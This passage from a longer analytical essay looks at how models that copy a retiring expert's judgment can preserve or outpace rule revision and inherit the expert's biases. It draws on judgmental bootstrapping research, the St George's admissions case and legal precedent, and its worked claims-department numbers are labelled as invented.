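How fast successors revise the rules may depend as much on where they come from as on how many there are. If the claims department fills its vacancies with people Ruth trained, they may keep most of her rules, while assessors from a rival insurer would bring their own. A respected expert's departure may also free colleagues to try something else, and a model that everybody knows as "Ruth's judgment" could reduce that freedom. Nobody has tested whether a model does this, and the effect may be weaker among assessors,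 who have less reason than scientists to fear a public dispute with a senior figure.

### How soon professional knowledge goes out of date

Medicine has better records than most professions of accepted practices that turned out to be wrong. A medical reversal occurs when a new trial finds that an established practice works no better than an earlier or simpler one. Counting reversals would give a yearly rate of revision only if researchers followed a fixed set of practices over time.

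As an invented example, suppose that researchers follow 100 systematic reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question, and that new evidence overturns the conclusions of half of them within five and a half years. If the rate were constant, new evidence would overturn about 12 per cent of the remaining reviews each year.

Such a figure would describe how quickly reasons for revision appear, and doctors might take much longer to act on them. Medicine also produces far more research than insurance does. Few people run trials on whether a late visit to the doctor indicates a minor neck injury, so claims assessors could hold a false belief for decades without meeting any evidence against it. No trial could supply the reason to revise a norm, such as what counts as fair compensation.

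### A formula for the claims department

A simple formula can combine turnover with the habits of newcomers. Suppose that a fraction r of the department's assessors leaves each year and newcomers fill the vacancies. Each newcomer learns the rules that a typical colleague follows, but drops each rule with chance q. Assessors who stay do not change their rules. The staff who remain, a share 1 − r, keep all the original rules they had. The newcomers, a share r, keep only 1 − q of them. The department as a whole therefore keeps (1 − r) + r(1 − q), or 1 − rq, of what it had the year before. After t years, the share of the original rules that an average assessor still follows is

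H(t) = (1 − rq)^t.

In an example with invented values, 12 per cent of assessors leave each year (r = 0.12) and each newcomer drops a quarter of the inherited rules (q = 0.25). The department then loses 3 per cent of its remaining original rules each year. After ten years it still has a share of 0.97^10, or about 0.74, which is about 147 of the 200 rules.

A model that nobody reviews still applies all 200 rules, so the revision gap is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. If staff review the model every year and each original rule has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced at each review, the model keeps 0.90^10, or about 0.35, of the rules after ten years (about 70 rules). The gap is then 0.35 − 0.74 = −0.39, which means the model has moved away from the retired assessors' judgment much faster than their human successors would have.

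When both rates are constant, the model falls behind if it replaces rules at a yearly rate below rq, and runs ahead if the rate is above rq. In this example the two keep pace at 3 per cent a year, which means replacing six rules in the first year and slightly fewer each year after. An annual review that changes only one or two rules would still let a gap build up.

### How far the result depends on the inputs

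The values of r and q are guesses, and other reasonable guesses give very different answers. The comparison below uses only invented inputs and covers ten years. The two models are the same as before, with 200 original rules left in the unreviewed one and 70 in the one that staff review yearly.

| Assumptions about human successors | Original rules they would still follow | Gap, unreviewed model | Gap, yearly review |
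|---|---|---|---|
| Few leave and newcomers conform (r = 0.05, q = 0.10) | 190 | 0.05 | −0.60 |
| Starting example (r = 0.12, q = 0.25) | 147 | 0.26 | −0.39 |
| Starting example, but newcomers learn from the original manual | 164 | 0.18 | −0.47 |
| Starting example, but assessors who stay also drop 5 per cent of their original rules a year | 93 | 0.54 | −0.11 |
| Many leave and newcomers change a lot (r = 0.30, q = 0.50) | 39 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

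An unreviewed model keeps all of the expert's judgments, so its gap can never be negative, but in these cases it ranges from trivial to very large. Yearly review revises the judgments faster than successors would have in every case except the last.

Revision by people who stay has a large effect because they far outnumber newcomers. If Kiley and Vaisey's survey figures applied to the department, the assessors who stay would drop perhaps half a per cent of their rules a year, and the average assessor would still follow about 141 rules after a decade. If they dropped 5 per cent a year, the average would be 93. An organization therefore needs to know whether its staff learn from results or receive new instructions, as well as its turnover rate.

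Whether newcomers learn from colleagues or from the original manual matters more as time passes. A rule that one assessor drops tends to disappear from the next assessor's training if newcomers learn from colleagues, but every recruit who learns from the manual meets it again. With the values in the starting example, successors who learn from colleagues would follow about 80 of the original rules after thirty years, compared with about 151 for those who learn from the manual. A model that nobody updates can act like the manual, so an organization that estimates H(t) by watching assessors who learn alongside the model will tend to underestimate the gap.

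The formula also assumes gradual change, but a new head of claims, like a new majority on a court, may abandon forty rules in a month. It also leaves out the new knowledge that newcomers bring, which is part of the benefit of turnover in James March's model of organizational learning.

An organization with good records can measure some of what it would otherwise have to guess. Suppose the claims department finds a manual written ten years before it installed the model, and compares it with files that assessors closed just before the installation. If the assessors were still applying 150 of the manual's 200 rules, the department had been losing about 2.8 per cent of its rules a year. This estimate includes revision by assessors who stayed, and the department does not need to know r or q separately.

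The manual may not match what assessors did when it was new, so files from that period are a better starting point where they exist. The past rate may also overstate the future rate if successors now handle fewer claims unaided and have less chance to notice a bad rule. Calculating separate rates for factual beliefs and norms would be sensible. A range, such as 1 to 5 per cent a year, would reflect what the department knows more accurately than a single figure.

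### Revision is not always improvement

A small or negative gap is not necessarily good, because successors also discard sound rules, especially when nobody has told them the reasons behind those rules. In the spaghetti-tower chains where builders expected no stability test, later builders abandoned much of the original design, but their towers were not significantly taller than the earlier ones. Chains that began with the tripod also built taller towers overall than chains that began with the square base, so freedom to revise did not reliably make up for inheriting the worse design.

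The evidence from the life sciences is more favourable, because newcomers to a field after a star's death produced a disproportionate share of highly cited papers. Citations show that other scientists found the work useful, though they do not prove that it was right. Scientists also publish their reasons and compete to find faults in one another's work, so they have more ways than a claims department to tell a good revision from a bad one.

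The formula can show how much depends on successors' ability to tell sound rules from outdated ones. Suppose that 150 of the 200 rules are sound and 50 are outdated. In the starting example, newcomers drop a quarter of all rules without regard to quality, and after ten years they have lost about 39 sound rules and 13 outdated ones. Now suppose that newcomers drop each sound rule with a chance of 10 per cent and each outdated rule with a chance of 70 per cent. They still start by dropping a quarter of the rules on average, but after ten years they have lost about 17 sound rules and 29 outdated ones.

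An unreviewed model would have a gap of 0.26 against the careless successors and 0.23 against the discerning ones. These gaps are similar, but in the careless case the model has preserved far more good rules than bad ones, while in the discerning case it has mainly prevented useful corrections. Similarly, frequent staff review can remove good rules as well as bad ones. If each yearly review replaced rules regardless of quality, about 98 of the 150 sound rules would be gone after ten years, and the department would be better off only if the replacements were as good.

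Successors can judge a rule better if they know why it exists, but reasons may not survive being passed on.

*Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes experiments in which people passed information along chains of four generations. Each chain began with a safety warning and its reason, such as that certain imaginary creatures should avoid purple berries because the berries are poisonous to them. New norms could emerge along the way. If something similar happens in an office, a practical warning may turn into a plain rule about what assessors must or must not do.

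The claims department's unwritten exception for rural claimants is vulnerable in this way. A successor who knows that the exception exists because rural claimants wait a long time for appointments can keep it while the waits last and end it if a clinic opens nearby. But if the successor knows only that Ruth was lenient with farmers, they might abolish the exception as favouritism, and the department would record the change as a revision.

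## Finding the errors and biases the model has copied

Successors can correct a bad rule only if somebody notices it. Noticing may become harder once a model applies the rule, because a model that copies an expert is often more accurate than the expert, and good overall results give people little reason to look for mistakes. Psychologists have built such models since the 1960s, and their research explains how a model can be more accurate than the expert it copies and still keep the expert's errors and biases.

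### How a copy can beat the expert

In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a simple statistical model to an expert's own decisions. The expert judges a set of cases from facts that can be expressed as numbers. The researcher then uses regression, a standard method for finding the weights that best reproduce a set of results, to estimate how much each fact counted in the expert's decisions. For a new case, the model gives

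Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ,

where the Xs are the facts (psychologists call them cues), the bs are their weights and a is a constant. Y′ is a prediction of what the expert would say. The real outcomes play no part in fitting the model.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists, who had used eleven scores from a personality test to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist and compared the model's and the psychologist's judgments with the patients' actual diagnoses. The model was more accurate than its psychologist in 86 per cent of comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 79 per cent of comparisons.

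Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired or distracted, so they may judge the same patient differently on different days. A model always produces the same output from the same scores.

Robyn Dawes found a similar effect in real admissions decisions for a psychology PhD program at the University of Oregon. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that Dawes's model matched the admissions committee's ratings of 384 applicants fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.78 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A year later, the model's scores predicted the success of 19 admitted students better than the committee's ratings did. Armstrong reviewed eleven such comparisons from several fields, and the models did better than the experts in eight, equally well in two and worse in one.

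### The lens model equation

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised, treats a judgment and the real outcome as two results of the same cues. An expert is accurate to the extent that they use the cues in the way the cues relate to the outcome. The lens model equation divides this accuracy into parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

The values below come from Goldberg's typical psychologist and from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which reviews 259 judgment tasks.

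| Symbol | Meaning | Goldberg's typical psychologist | Average of 259 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_a | The expert's accuracy, as a correlation between judgments and outcomes | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| G | How well the expert's weights match the best weights | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| R_e | How accurately the cues predict the outcome when they have the best weights | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| R_s | How consistently the expert follows their own weights | 0.77 | 0.80 |
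| C | How far the expert's departures from their weights track what the best weights miss | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| G·R_e | The accuracy of the expert's model | 0.31 | 0.64 |

A model of the expert is perfectly consistent, so R_s becomes 1 and the second half of the equation disappears, leaving G·R_e. Inconsistency lowered the accuracy of Goldberg's typical psychologist by about 0.07, while insights that a weighted sum cannot express raised it by a little under 0.05. The model has neither the inconsistency nor the insights, so its accuracy is nearly 0.03 higher than the psychologist's.

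The model also inherits G, the match between the psychologist's weights and the best ones. With the best weights, the same eleven scores would have given an accuracy of 0.46. Correcting the weights would have raised accuracy by about 0.15, roughly five times as much as removing the inconsistency did. An organization pleased with the gain from consistency may never check the weights.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that the model's advantage shrinks when the judges have more experience or can learn from the task. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts use information or combinations of cues that the models leave out. A claims department copying assessors with thirty years' experience should therefore expect a smaller gain than these averages imply.

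The averages are also uncertain. Only 48 of the tasks came from field studies, and the published version of the review (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have distorted their estimates.

### How much the expert's weights contribute

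In 1971, Dawes argued that experts follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that a model extracts the principles. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong". A research assistant had built 10,000 models with random weights for each prediction task. The only constraint was that each cue had to count in a sensible direction, so that a higher test score always helped an applicant.

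In three of five comparisons, the random models were on average more accurate than the models of the experts. Models that gave every cue equal weight were more accurate than the models of the experts in all five. For the Oregon admissions committee, the correlation with later faculty ratings was 0.19 for the committee, 0.25 for its model, 0.39 for the random models and 0.48 for equal weights.

These results suggest that the experts contributed mainly by knowing which facts mattered and in which direction. The exact weights they gave those facts, which can reflect prejudice, may have added little or done harm. The claims department could test this by comparing its assessors' model with one that gives every cue equal weight. If the assessors' model is no more accurate, the department has little reason to preserve their weights. But equal weights would not help if the experts had used a cue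 that should not count at all, such as an applicant's surname.

### Why consistency preserves bias

Statisticians divide the error in a set of judgments into bias (the average error) and noise (the unpredictable variation around that average). Bias in this sense may affect everyone or only one kind of case. The mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise.

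Suppose Ruth, the retired assessor, offered claimants $400 less than a fair amount on average, and her offers also varied by about $600 for no good reason. In hundreds of dollars, her bias is 4 and her noise is 6, so her mean squared error is 16 + 36 = 52. A model of Ruth keeps the bias of 4 but might reduce the noise to 1, for a mean squared error of 16 + 1 = 17. The model is much more accurate than Ruth, but bias now makes up 94 per cent of the error and affects every claimant.

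Some claimants had benefited from the noise in Ruth's offers. If her variation followed a bell curve, about one claimant in four received a fair offer or better simply because she was feeling generous. Under the model, only about one in 30,000 would. Armstrong makes a similar point about academic journals, whose reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings. Researchers with such findings have a better chance when reviewers are unreliable, because a perfectly consistent reviewer would reject them every time.

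Correlation, the usual measure of success in this research, would not reveal Ruth's bias. It measures whether higher offers go to people with worse injuries, and it stays the same if every offer is $400 too low. A model can therefore score higher than its expert on correlation even if its offers are all too low.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can apply it "blindly" when they lack information about outcomes. That may be good advice for someone who wants better predictions on average, but without outcomes, nobody can tell whether the experts were wrong in the same direction each time. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse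 that information too.

Unlike these simple formulas, language models can take in a whole file instead of a few numbers, so they may capture some of the insight that a weighted sum loses. But they may also pick up prejudices from details that nobody thought to code as a cue, and they can give different answers to the same case. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned a language model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. The participants were not professional experts, but the result shows how closely fine-tuning can copy human choices, including poor ones.

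### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s, Dr Geoffrey Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to help choose which applicants to interview. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that it was meant to save work and remove inconsistencies in how staff handled applications. Franglen studied how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

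The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and applicants from racial minorities scores that reduced their chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record. About 2,000 people applied each year, and as many as 60 may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. If 60 missed one every year from 1982 to 1986, the total would be about 300.

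Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected an existing bias rather than introducing a new one. Its gradings closely matched the panel's, a sign that the copying had worked. Anyone who judged the program by that match would have counted its discrimination as accuracy.

Two senior lecturers at the school, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, exposed the program. They had compared the surnames of final-year students at eleven London medical schools and found large differences between the schools. In December 1986 they told the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law, that the program discriminated unfairly. Colleagues shunned Collier for speaking out.

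The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It chose not to issue a formal notice against the school, which cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. The commission criticized staff for not knowing what the program contained, and those who did know for not reporting it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program does, and that nobody be solely responsible for any stage.

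St George's looked better than many of its rivals. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European surnames, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. But it is hard to judge discrimination from the make-up of a student body without knowing the make-up of the applicants, and nobody collected that information in the 1980s.

### Whether a program's bias is easier to find and repair

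Defenders of models reply that a bias in a program is easier to find and repair than the same bias in a person. Consistency supports this argument because it makes a bias easier to detect. Suppose that assessors offer rural claimants $100 less on average than city claimants for the same injury. An auditor could look for this bias by comparing pairs of claims that differ only in the address. With noise of $600, the auditor would need about 288 pairs before the average difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With noise of $100, about 8 pairs would be enough. A program that always gives the same answer would need only one pair.

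At St George's, anyone with access to the program could have entered the same application under two surnames and seen the score change. Detecting discrimination by human selectors took far more work. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990 and found that applicants from ethnic minorities were disadvantaged at 12 of them.

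The program made discrimination easy to demonstrate, but it ran for years before the two lecturers reported it. Many staff had never looked inside it, and some who knew about the bias kept quiet.

The study by McManus and colleagues is also relevant to the revision gap, because if people were still making biased selections at many schools in 1990, the panel at St George's might have discriminated for just as long without a program. The program may even have ended the discrimination sooner by giving the commission something definite to examine. Nobody can know what the panel would have done, but the case is better evidence that models copy bias than that they prolong it.

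A programmer can delete an explicit rule about surnames. Amazon had a harder problem with an experimental recruiting tool trained on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers noticed the problem within about a year and made the program neutral to such terms, but they could not be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company eventually disbanded the team. This quick discovery of a bias supports the defenders' argument about detection, but their argument about repair is weaker when a model has learned its judgment from examples.

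### Comparing the model with outcomes

An audit should start by comparing the model's judgments with what happened to the people or things judged, because agreement with the experts shows only that the model copied them faithfully. In a 1917 study that Armstrong describes, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely, but its predictions had little relation to the actual yield. The model showed that the experts had given too much weight to the length of the ear.

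Comparing each cue with outcomes can locate a mistake more precisely. In another study, fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions rose with how suspicious a patient seemed (a correlation of 0.49), but suspiciousness had almost no relation to the assaults patients later committed (−0.03). The claims department could test its two-week rule the same way, by checking a year later whether people who saw a doctor late had recovered any sooner. It should also measure errors separately for rural and city claimants, since a small average error can hide a large one for a minority.

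The auditor has to choose an outcome that measures what the experts were trying to predict. The model did worse than the experts in only one of Armstrong's eleven comparisons. In that study, 116 interviewers rated Israeli conscripts on their likely success, and the researchers checked the ratings against disciplinary offences. The interviewers favoured independent recruits, which Armstrong counts as a wrong rule that the model applied consistently. But independence might help a soldier succeed in ways that a disciplinary record does not show.

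The auditor can report how often a norm, such as the $4,000 limit on minor neck injuries, determines the result of a case and whom it affects, but cannot use outcomes to tell whether the norm is right.

### When the outcome was never seen

Experts' decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The Oregon committee considered 384 applicants, but Dawes could check the predictions for only 19 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Some rejected applicants might have done very well. St George's had the same gap in its records, because applicants who weren't interviewed never sat the school's exams.

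In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial solution while studying bail in New York City. Judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and only those who go home can miss their court date. Some judges are more lenient than others, although they receive similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and used an algorithm to choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. They then compared the algorithm's decisions with the stricter judge's. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court appearances by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people. Their algorithm learned from outcomes, but the same comparison can test a model that learned from experts.

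Suppose the claims department learns how badly claimants are hurt only if it sends them for a specialist examination. Two assessors each receive 100 similar claims. The first sends 60 people. The second sends 30, and 12 of them turn out to have serious injuries. An auditor could give the model the first assessor's 60 files, without the results, and ask it to choose 30 people to send. If 18 of those have serious injuries, the model has chosen better than the second assessor. The test doesn't cover people whom neither assessor would have sent.

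This method depends on having several decision-makers who differ. Once staff follow one model's recommendation on every claim, the differences that provide the evidence disappear. The department should therefore record which assessor handled each claim before the assessors retire. Afterwards, it could send a small random sample of claimants for examination against the model's advice. This would cost money, but an unnecessary examination does little harm, so it is much easier to justify than releasing people from jail at random.

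### Keeping the experts' disagreements

Averaging experts' answers removes noise, but it can also hide a dispute. In Goldberg's study, the average judgment of all 29 psychologists had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. But if eight assessors think a neck injury is worth $4,000 and four think it is worth $8,000, the average is about $5,300, an amount that none of them recommended. Successors using a model trained on that average could not tell from its output that a third of the experts rejected the usual figure.

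Armstrong advises building a separate model for each of five to ten experts, preferably experts who differ, and then comparing the models. This can show which factors each expert gives weight to. If one assessor's model gives no weight to late visits to the doctor and is just as accurate as the others, the department has a reason to question the two-week rule.

The auditor also needs to know whether experts disagree because they hold different standards or because they are inconsistent. One way to find out is to give each expert some cases twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answers. In a study of bankruptcy predictions, experts who saw ten cases again gave the same judgment 89 per cent of the time. An assessor who values the same injury at $4,000 in March and $8,000 in April is probably being inconsistent. If two assessors disagree but each repeats their own figure,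 they hold different standards, and the department should store both figures with their reasons.

The corn experts agreed with each other and were wrong, so agreement among experts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. An organization whose experts all trained under the same person could include a few outsiders in the comparison.

### Changing one detail at a time

The last step is to give the model pairs of cases that differ in only one detail. For St George's, an auditor would have changed the surname, then the place of birth, then the sex, and recorded how far the score moved each time. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so the auditor should run each version several times. The auditor should also test how much harmless changes in wording alone move the answer.

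Such tests find only the biases that follow directly from the changed detail. If the claims department moves an imaginary claimant from a city to a village, the two-week rule gives the same offer, because it does not use the address. Rural claimants still lose money, because they wait longer for appointments. To find this bias, the auditor also has to change the waiting time, see that the offer falls, and then check who waits longest and whether a long wait means a slight injury. The last check needs the outcome data from the start of the audit.

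Changing a detail in a case to test for bias can make the case unrealistic. A man's résumé with "women's chess club captain" on it may confuse a model in ways that a real application would not. Auditors can reduce the problem by building test cases from real files and asking current staff whether they look plausible. They can also rerun these cases after launch, because new biases can appear as the model or its surroundings change.

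## Setting rules for overruling and expiry, with evidence from legal precedent

An audit can show that a captured rule is wrong, but somebody needs the authority to change it. If any assessor could edit the model's rules, two people with the same neck injury might get different offers a week apart, but if nobody could, the two-week rule would go on underpaying rural claimants. Courts in Britain and the United States have long faced this problem, because they decide new cases largely by following old ones.

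### Why courts follow decisions they disagree with

Under the doctrine of precedent, or stare decisis (Latin for "to stand by things decided"), a court follows the earlier decisions of higher courts and usually its own. Burrows (2024), in *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, explains that the binding part of an earlier decision is the rule or principle behind its result. Precedent makes a difference only when a judge thinks that rule is wrong, since a judge who agreed with it would apply it anyway.

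Courts accept the resulting mistakes partly because people rely on settled law when they sign contracts or arrange their property. The House of Lords' *Practice Statement (Judicial Precedent)* (1966) calls precedent an "indispensable foundation" that gives people some certainty in their affairs. The British charity Legal Action Group points out that precedent also promotes equality between parties before a court.

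The argument from reliance is weaker for the claims department. Claimants rarely know an insurer's private rules of thumb, so few would have planned around the $4,000 limit on minor neck injuries. The argument from equality, however, applies to an insurer as much as to a court.

A judge who dislikes a precedent can sometimes distinguish it by pointing to a factual difference that makes the old rule inapplicable to the new case. The rule remains in force for other cases. Overruling rejects the rule itself, and only some courts have the power to do it.

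### How precedent hardens

Ossification is the hardening of rules so that they outlast the reasons for them. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* describes three ways earlier decisions shape later ones. Each decision makes a similar one more likely. Legal change tends to come in bursts, but each burst has to build on existing law. The order in which questions reach the courts also affects the answers, because an early case narrows the options for a later one.

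The order in which claims arrive could cause the same trouble for the claims department. Suppose its assessors settled on $4,000 for neck injuries when most claims involved slow collisions, and later set the figure for back injuries at one and a half times that amount. If the serious back injuries had come first, both figures might have been higher. Anyone who wants to raise the neck figure now also has to decide what to do about the back figure. Bell similarly argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how far a legal approach can be changed depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it.

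Precedent may also make outdated rules harder to notice. *The Path Dependence of the Law* suggests that judges have less need to justify a decision when a case seems to raise nothing new, so they may miss a change in conditions. An assessor who approves the model's recommendation on a routine claim likewise has little reason to ask why the rule exists.

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) give a more hopeful account in *The Evolution of Common Law*, which presents a mathematical model of appeal courts. The judges in the model have their own policy preferences and can, with some effort, distinguish precedents. Their preferences move the law away from the most efficient rule. But to distinguish a case, a judge has to bring in a fact that the earlier rule ignored, so the law takes account of more facts over time. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that this improves the law on average, even though each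 judge pursues a personal agenda.

In the claims department, an assessor who sympathizes with farmers might argue that the two-week rule should not apply to people who live far from a clinic. A stingier colleague might argue that someone who played football in those two weeks deserves less. Both are biased, but the resulting rule uses two relevant facts that Ruth's version left out. If all the younger assessors were stingy, their exceptions would mostly cut payments, and no opposing bias would offset them.

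A judge's decision to distinguish a case can become a precedent. But when an assessor in the claims department raises an offer because the claimant lives forty miles from a clinic, the exception doesn't carry over to the next such claimant unless somebody adds it to the model.

### The House of Lords before and after 1966

The House of Lords was Britain's highest court until the UK Supreme Court replaced it in 2009. In *London Street Tramways v London County Council* (1898), it committed itself to following its own past decisions without exception, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In July 1966 the judges announced that they would still treat past decisions as normally binding, but would depart from a decision "when it appears right to do so".

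The House of Lords seems to have first used the new power explicitly in 1972, in the case of a six-year-old boy injured on a live electric railway line. The fence beside the line had been broken for several months. Under a 1929 House of Lords decision, an occupier of land owed trespassers no duty of care. The judges overruled that decision and held that the railway owed the boy a limited duty.

Burrows, a Supreme Court judge, counts 14 cases between 1966 and 2009 in which the House of Lords explicitly used the power, about one every three years. The legal scholar Alan Paterson counts almost 25. The Supreme Court explicitly used it only three times in its first 13 years. Both courts also overruled some decisions without mentioning the power, so these counts understate how often the law changed.

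The overruled decisions had lasted for very different periods. The courts overruled one about the human rights of British troops abroad after three years, one about local authorities' liability for defective buildings after about 13, one about doctors' duty to inform patients after 30, and *Sinclair v Brougham*, a 1914 decision, after 82.

The 1966 change resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances change a rule as a researcher might. The results suggest that a court can allow itself to overrule its precedents without unsettling the law every year. They do not show whether the judges used the power often enough, because most old decisions may have been sound or the judges may have been too cautious. The evidence is also limited because there is no matching court that stayed bound after 1966, and because judges could distinguish awkward precedents both before and after the change.

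In *Willers v Joyce* (2016), the UK Supreme Court repeated that later judges should not overrule a decision merely because they take a different view of the law. Without this limit, rules could change back and forth as judges are replaced. US Supreme Court judges disagreed bitterly about when to overrule precedent in 2022, when the court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The majority called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command", and the dissenting judges accused them of abandoning it.

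### What software adds

Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that writing a rule into software makes it harder to change. The paper is about courts in which human judges work alongside AI. These courts would still face all the usual obstacles to legal change, along with bureaucratic inertia and lobbying around the software itself. Crootof warns of a "technological deep state" that could resist a new government's policies. Software can also hide the fact that somebody chose a rule, because people may take a program's fixed options for the natural way to do things, whereas they can read a statute and object to it.

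Programmers make such choices even when a law looks simple. In an experiment that Crootof describes, groups of programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. On the same driving data, programs by those told to follow the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, while programs by those told to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5. The programmers disagreed about questions such as whether to ticket minor infractions and how much to allow for sensor error. A program applies its author's answers every time it runs, whereas a police officer decides these questions again at each stop.

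Crootof takes another part of the argument from the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, who observe that human judges are always "updating". Individual judges learn from new information and experience, and career changes, retirement and death keep the bench in a "constant state of generational flux". A model doesn't change in either way unless someone updates or replaces it.

Crootof doubts that letting a human judge override the software would be enough. Overrides are meant for unusual cases, but when social standards shift, a rule starts to give unfair results in ordinary ones. An assessor could correct the offer if the two-week rule underpaid one claimant a year, but if it underpaid every rural claimant, the assessor would have to override the model daily and might come to accept its figures as normal.

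Crootof's argument is a prediction, and some of it depends on how an organization builds its system. A skill file is far quicker to amend than a statute, but Allstate's inconsistent updating of Colossus shows that organizations can still fail to make easy changes. Crootof therefore calls for mandatory updates and some form of planned obsolescence, with a dedicated budget for both.

There is also an argument for lock-in. Crootof compares it to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. A claims department might deliberately make a rule of generous payment hard to change, in case a later manager wants to cut costs. But whoever holds power when the department builds the system decides for everyone who comes later.

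### Models that follow the law more strictly than judges

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that judges find patterns in earlier decisions and extend them to new cases, much as language models do with their training data. When several answers fit the past equally well, judges choose between them using considerations such as justice or policy. AI developers try to give their models principles such as helpfulness and fairness for the same purpose.

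In Caputo's account, the judge gives reasons, which guide whoever later uses the case as a precedent. A model can also write out reasons, but they normally affect its later decisions only if somebody stores them or trains the model on them. The parallel between judges and models is therefore weakest in how they revise old rules.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared a language model with 61 US federal judges by giving it a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to them. A passenger was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, and her pain, scarring and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

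Klerman and Spamann made eight versions of the case by varying three things. The first was whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas and the two lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The third was whether the driver or the passenger came across as more sympathetic.

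Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). It gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, whereas the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy for one side had no significant effect on the model or the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, and some older models scored as low as 50 per cent. In *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier experiment with a war crimes case, Posner and Saran found that a model followed precedent about as closely as law students did, and more closely than professional judges. Changing the model's instructions did not make it decide like the judges.

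The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's firm rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard.

The pattern of these departures fits judges using their judgment better than it fits random confusion, although 61 judges spread over eight versions is a small sample. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard allows more than one answer, so some of the supposed errors may have been lawful. Some judges may also have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. The departures could still have been mistakes, because the judges had only 50 minutes and some may have confused the state where the people lived with the state where the accident happened.

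Later events also give the second reading some support. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap as unconstitutional. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected such caps. The judges' reluctance was a sign that the rule had become hard to defend, though it did not cause these rulings. GPT-5's decisions gave no such sign because it applied the cap every time the law required it.

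A language model that reads the claims department's 200 rules may likewise apply them more strictly than the retired assessors did. If Ruth quietly ignored the two-week rule for farmers, colleagues could learn from her overrides that something was wrong with it. The department would lose that information if the model applied the rule to everyone and nobody recorded when assessors wanted to depart from it. It could recover some of it by asking the model which rules produce unfair results, which Posner and Saran did not ask GPT-5.

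Human judges may be less flexible than this comparison suggests. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted a separate statistical model to each judge in a group and found that small formulas could capture most of their decisions. The formulas sometimes differed greatly from judge to judge, so similar defendants received unequal treatment. If assessors are like these judges, each may be almost as rigid as a program, and much of the pressure to revise a rule comes from disagreement among assessors. Replacing them all with one model would make treatment more equal but remove that pressure.

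### Who may overrule a rule, and on what showing

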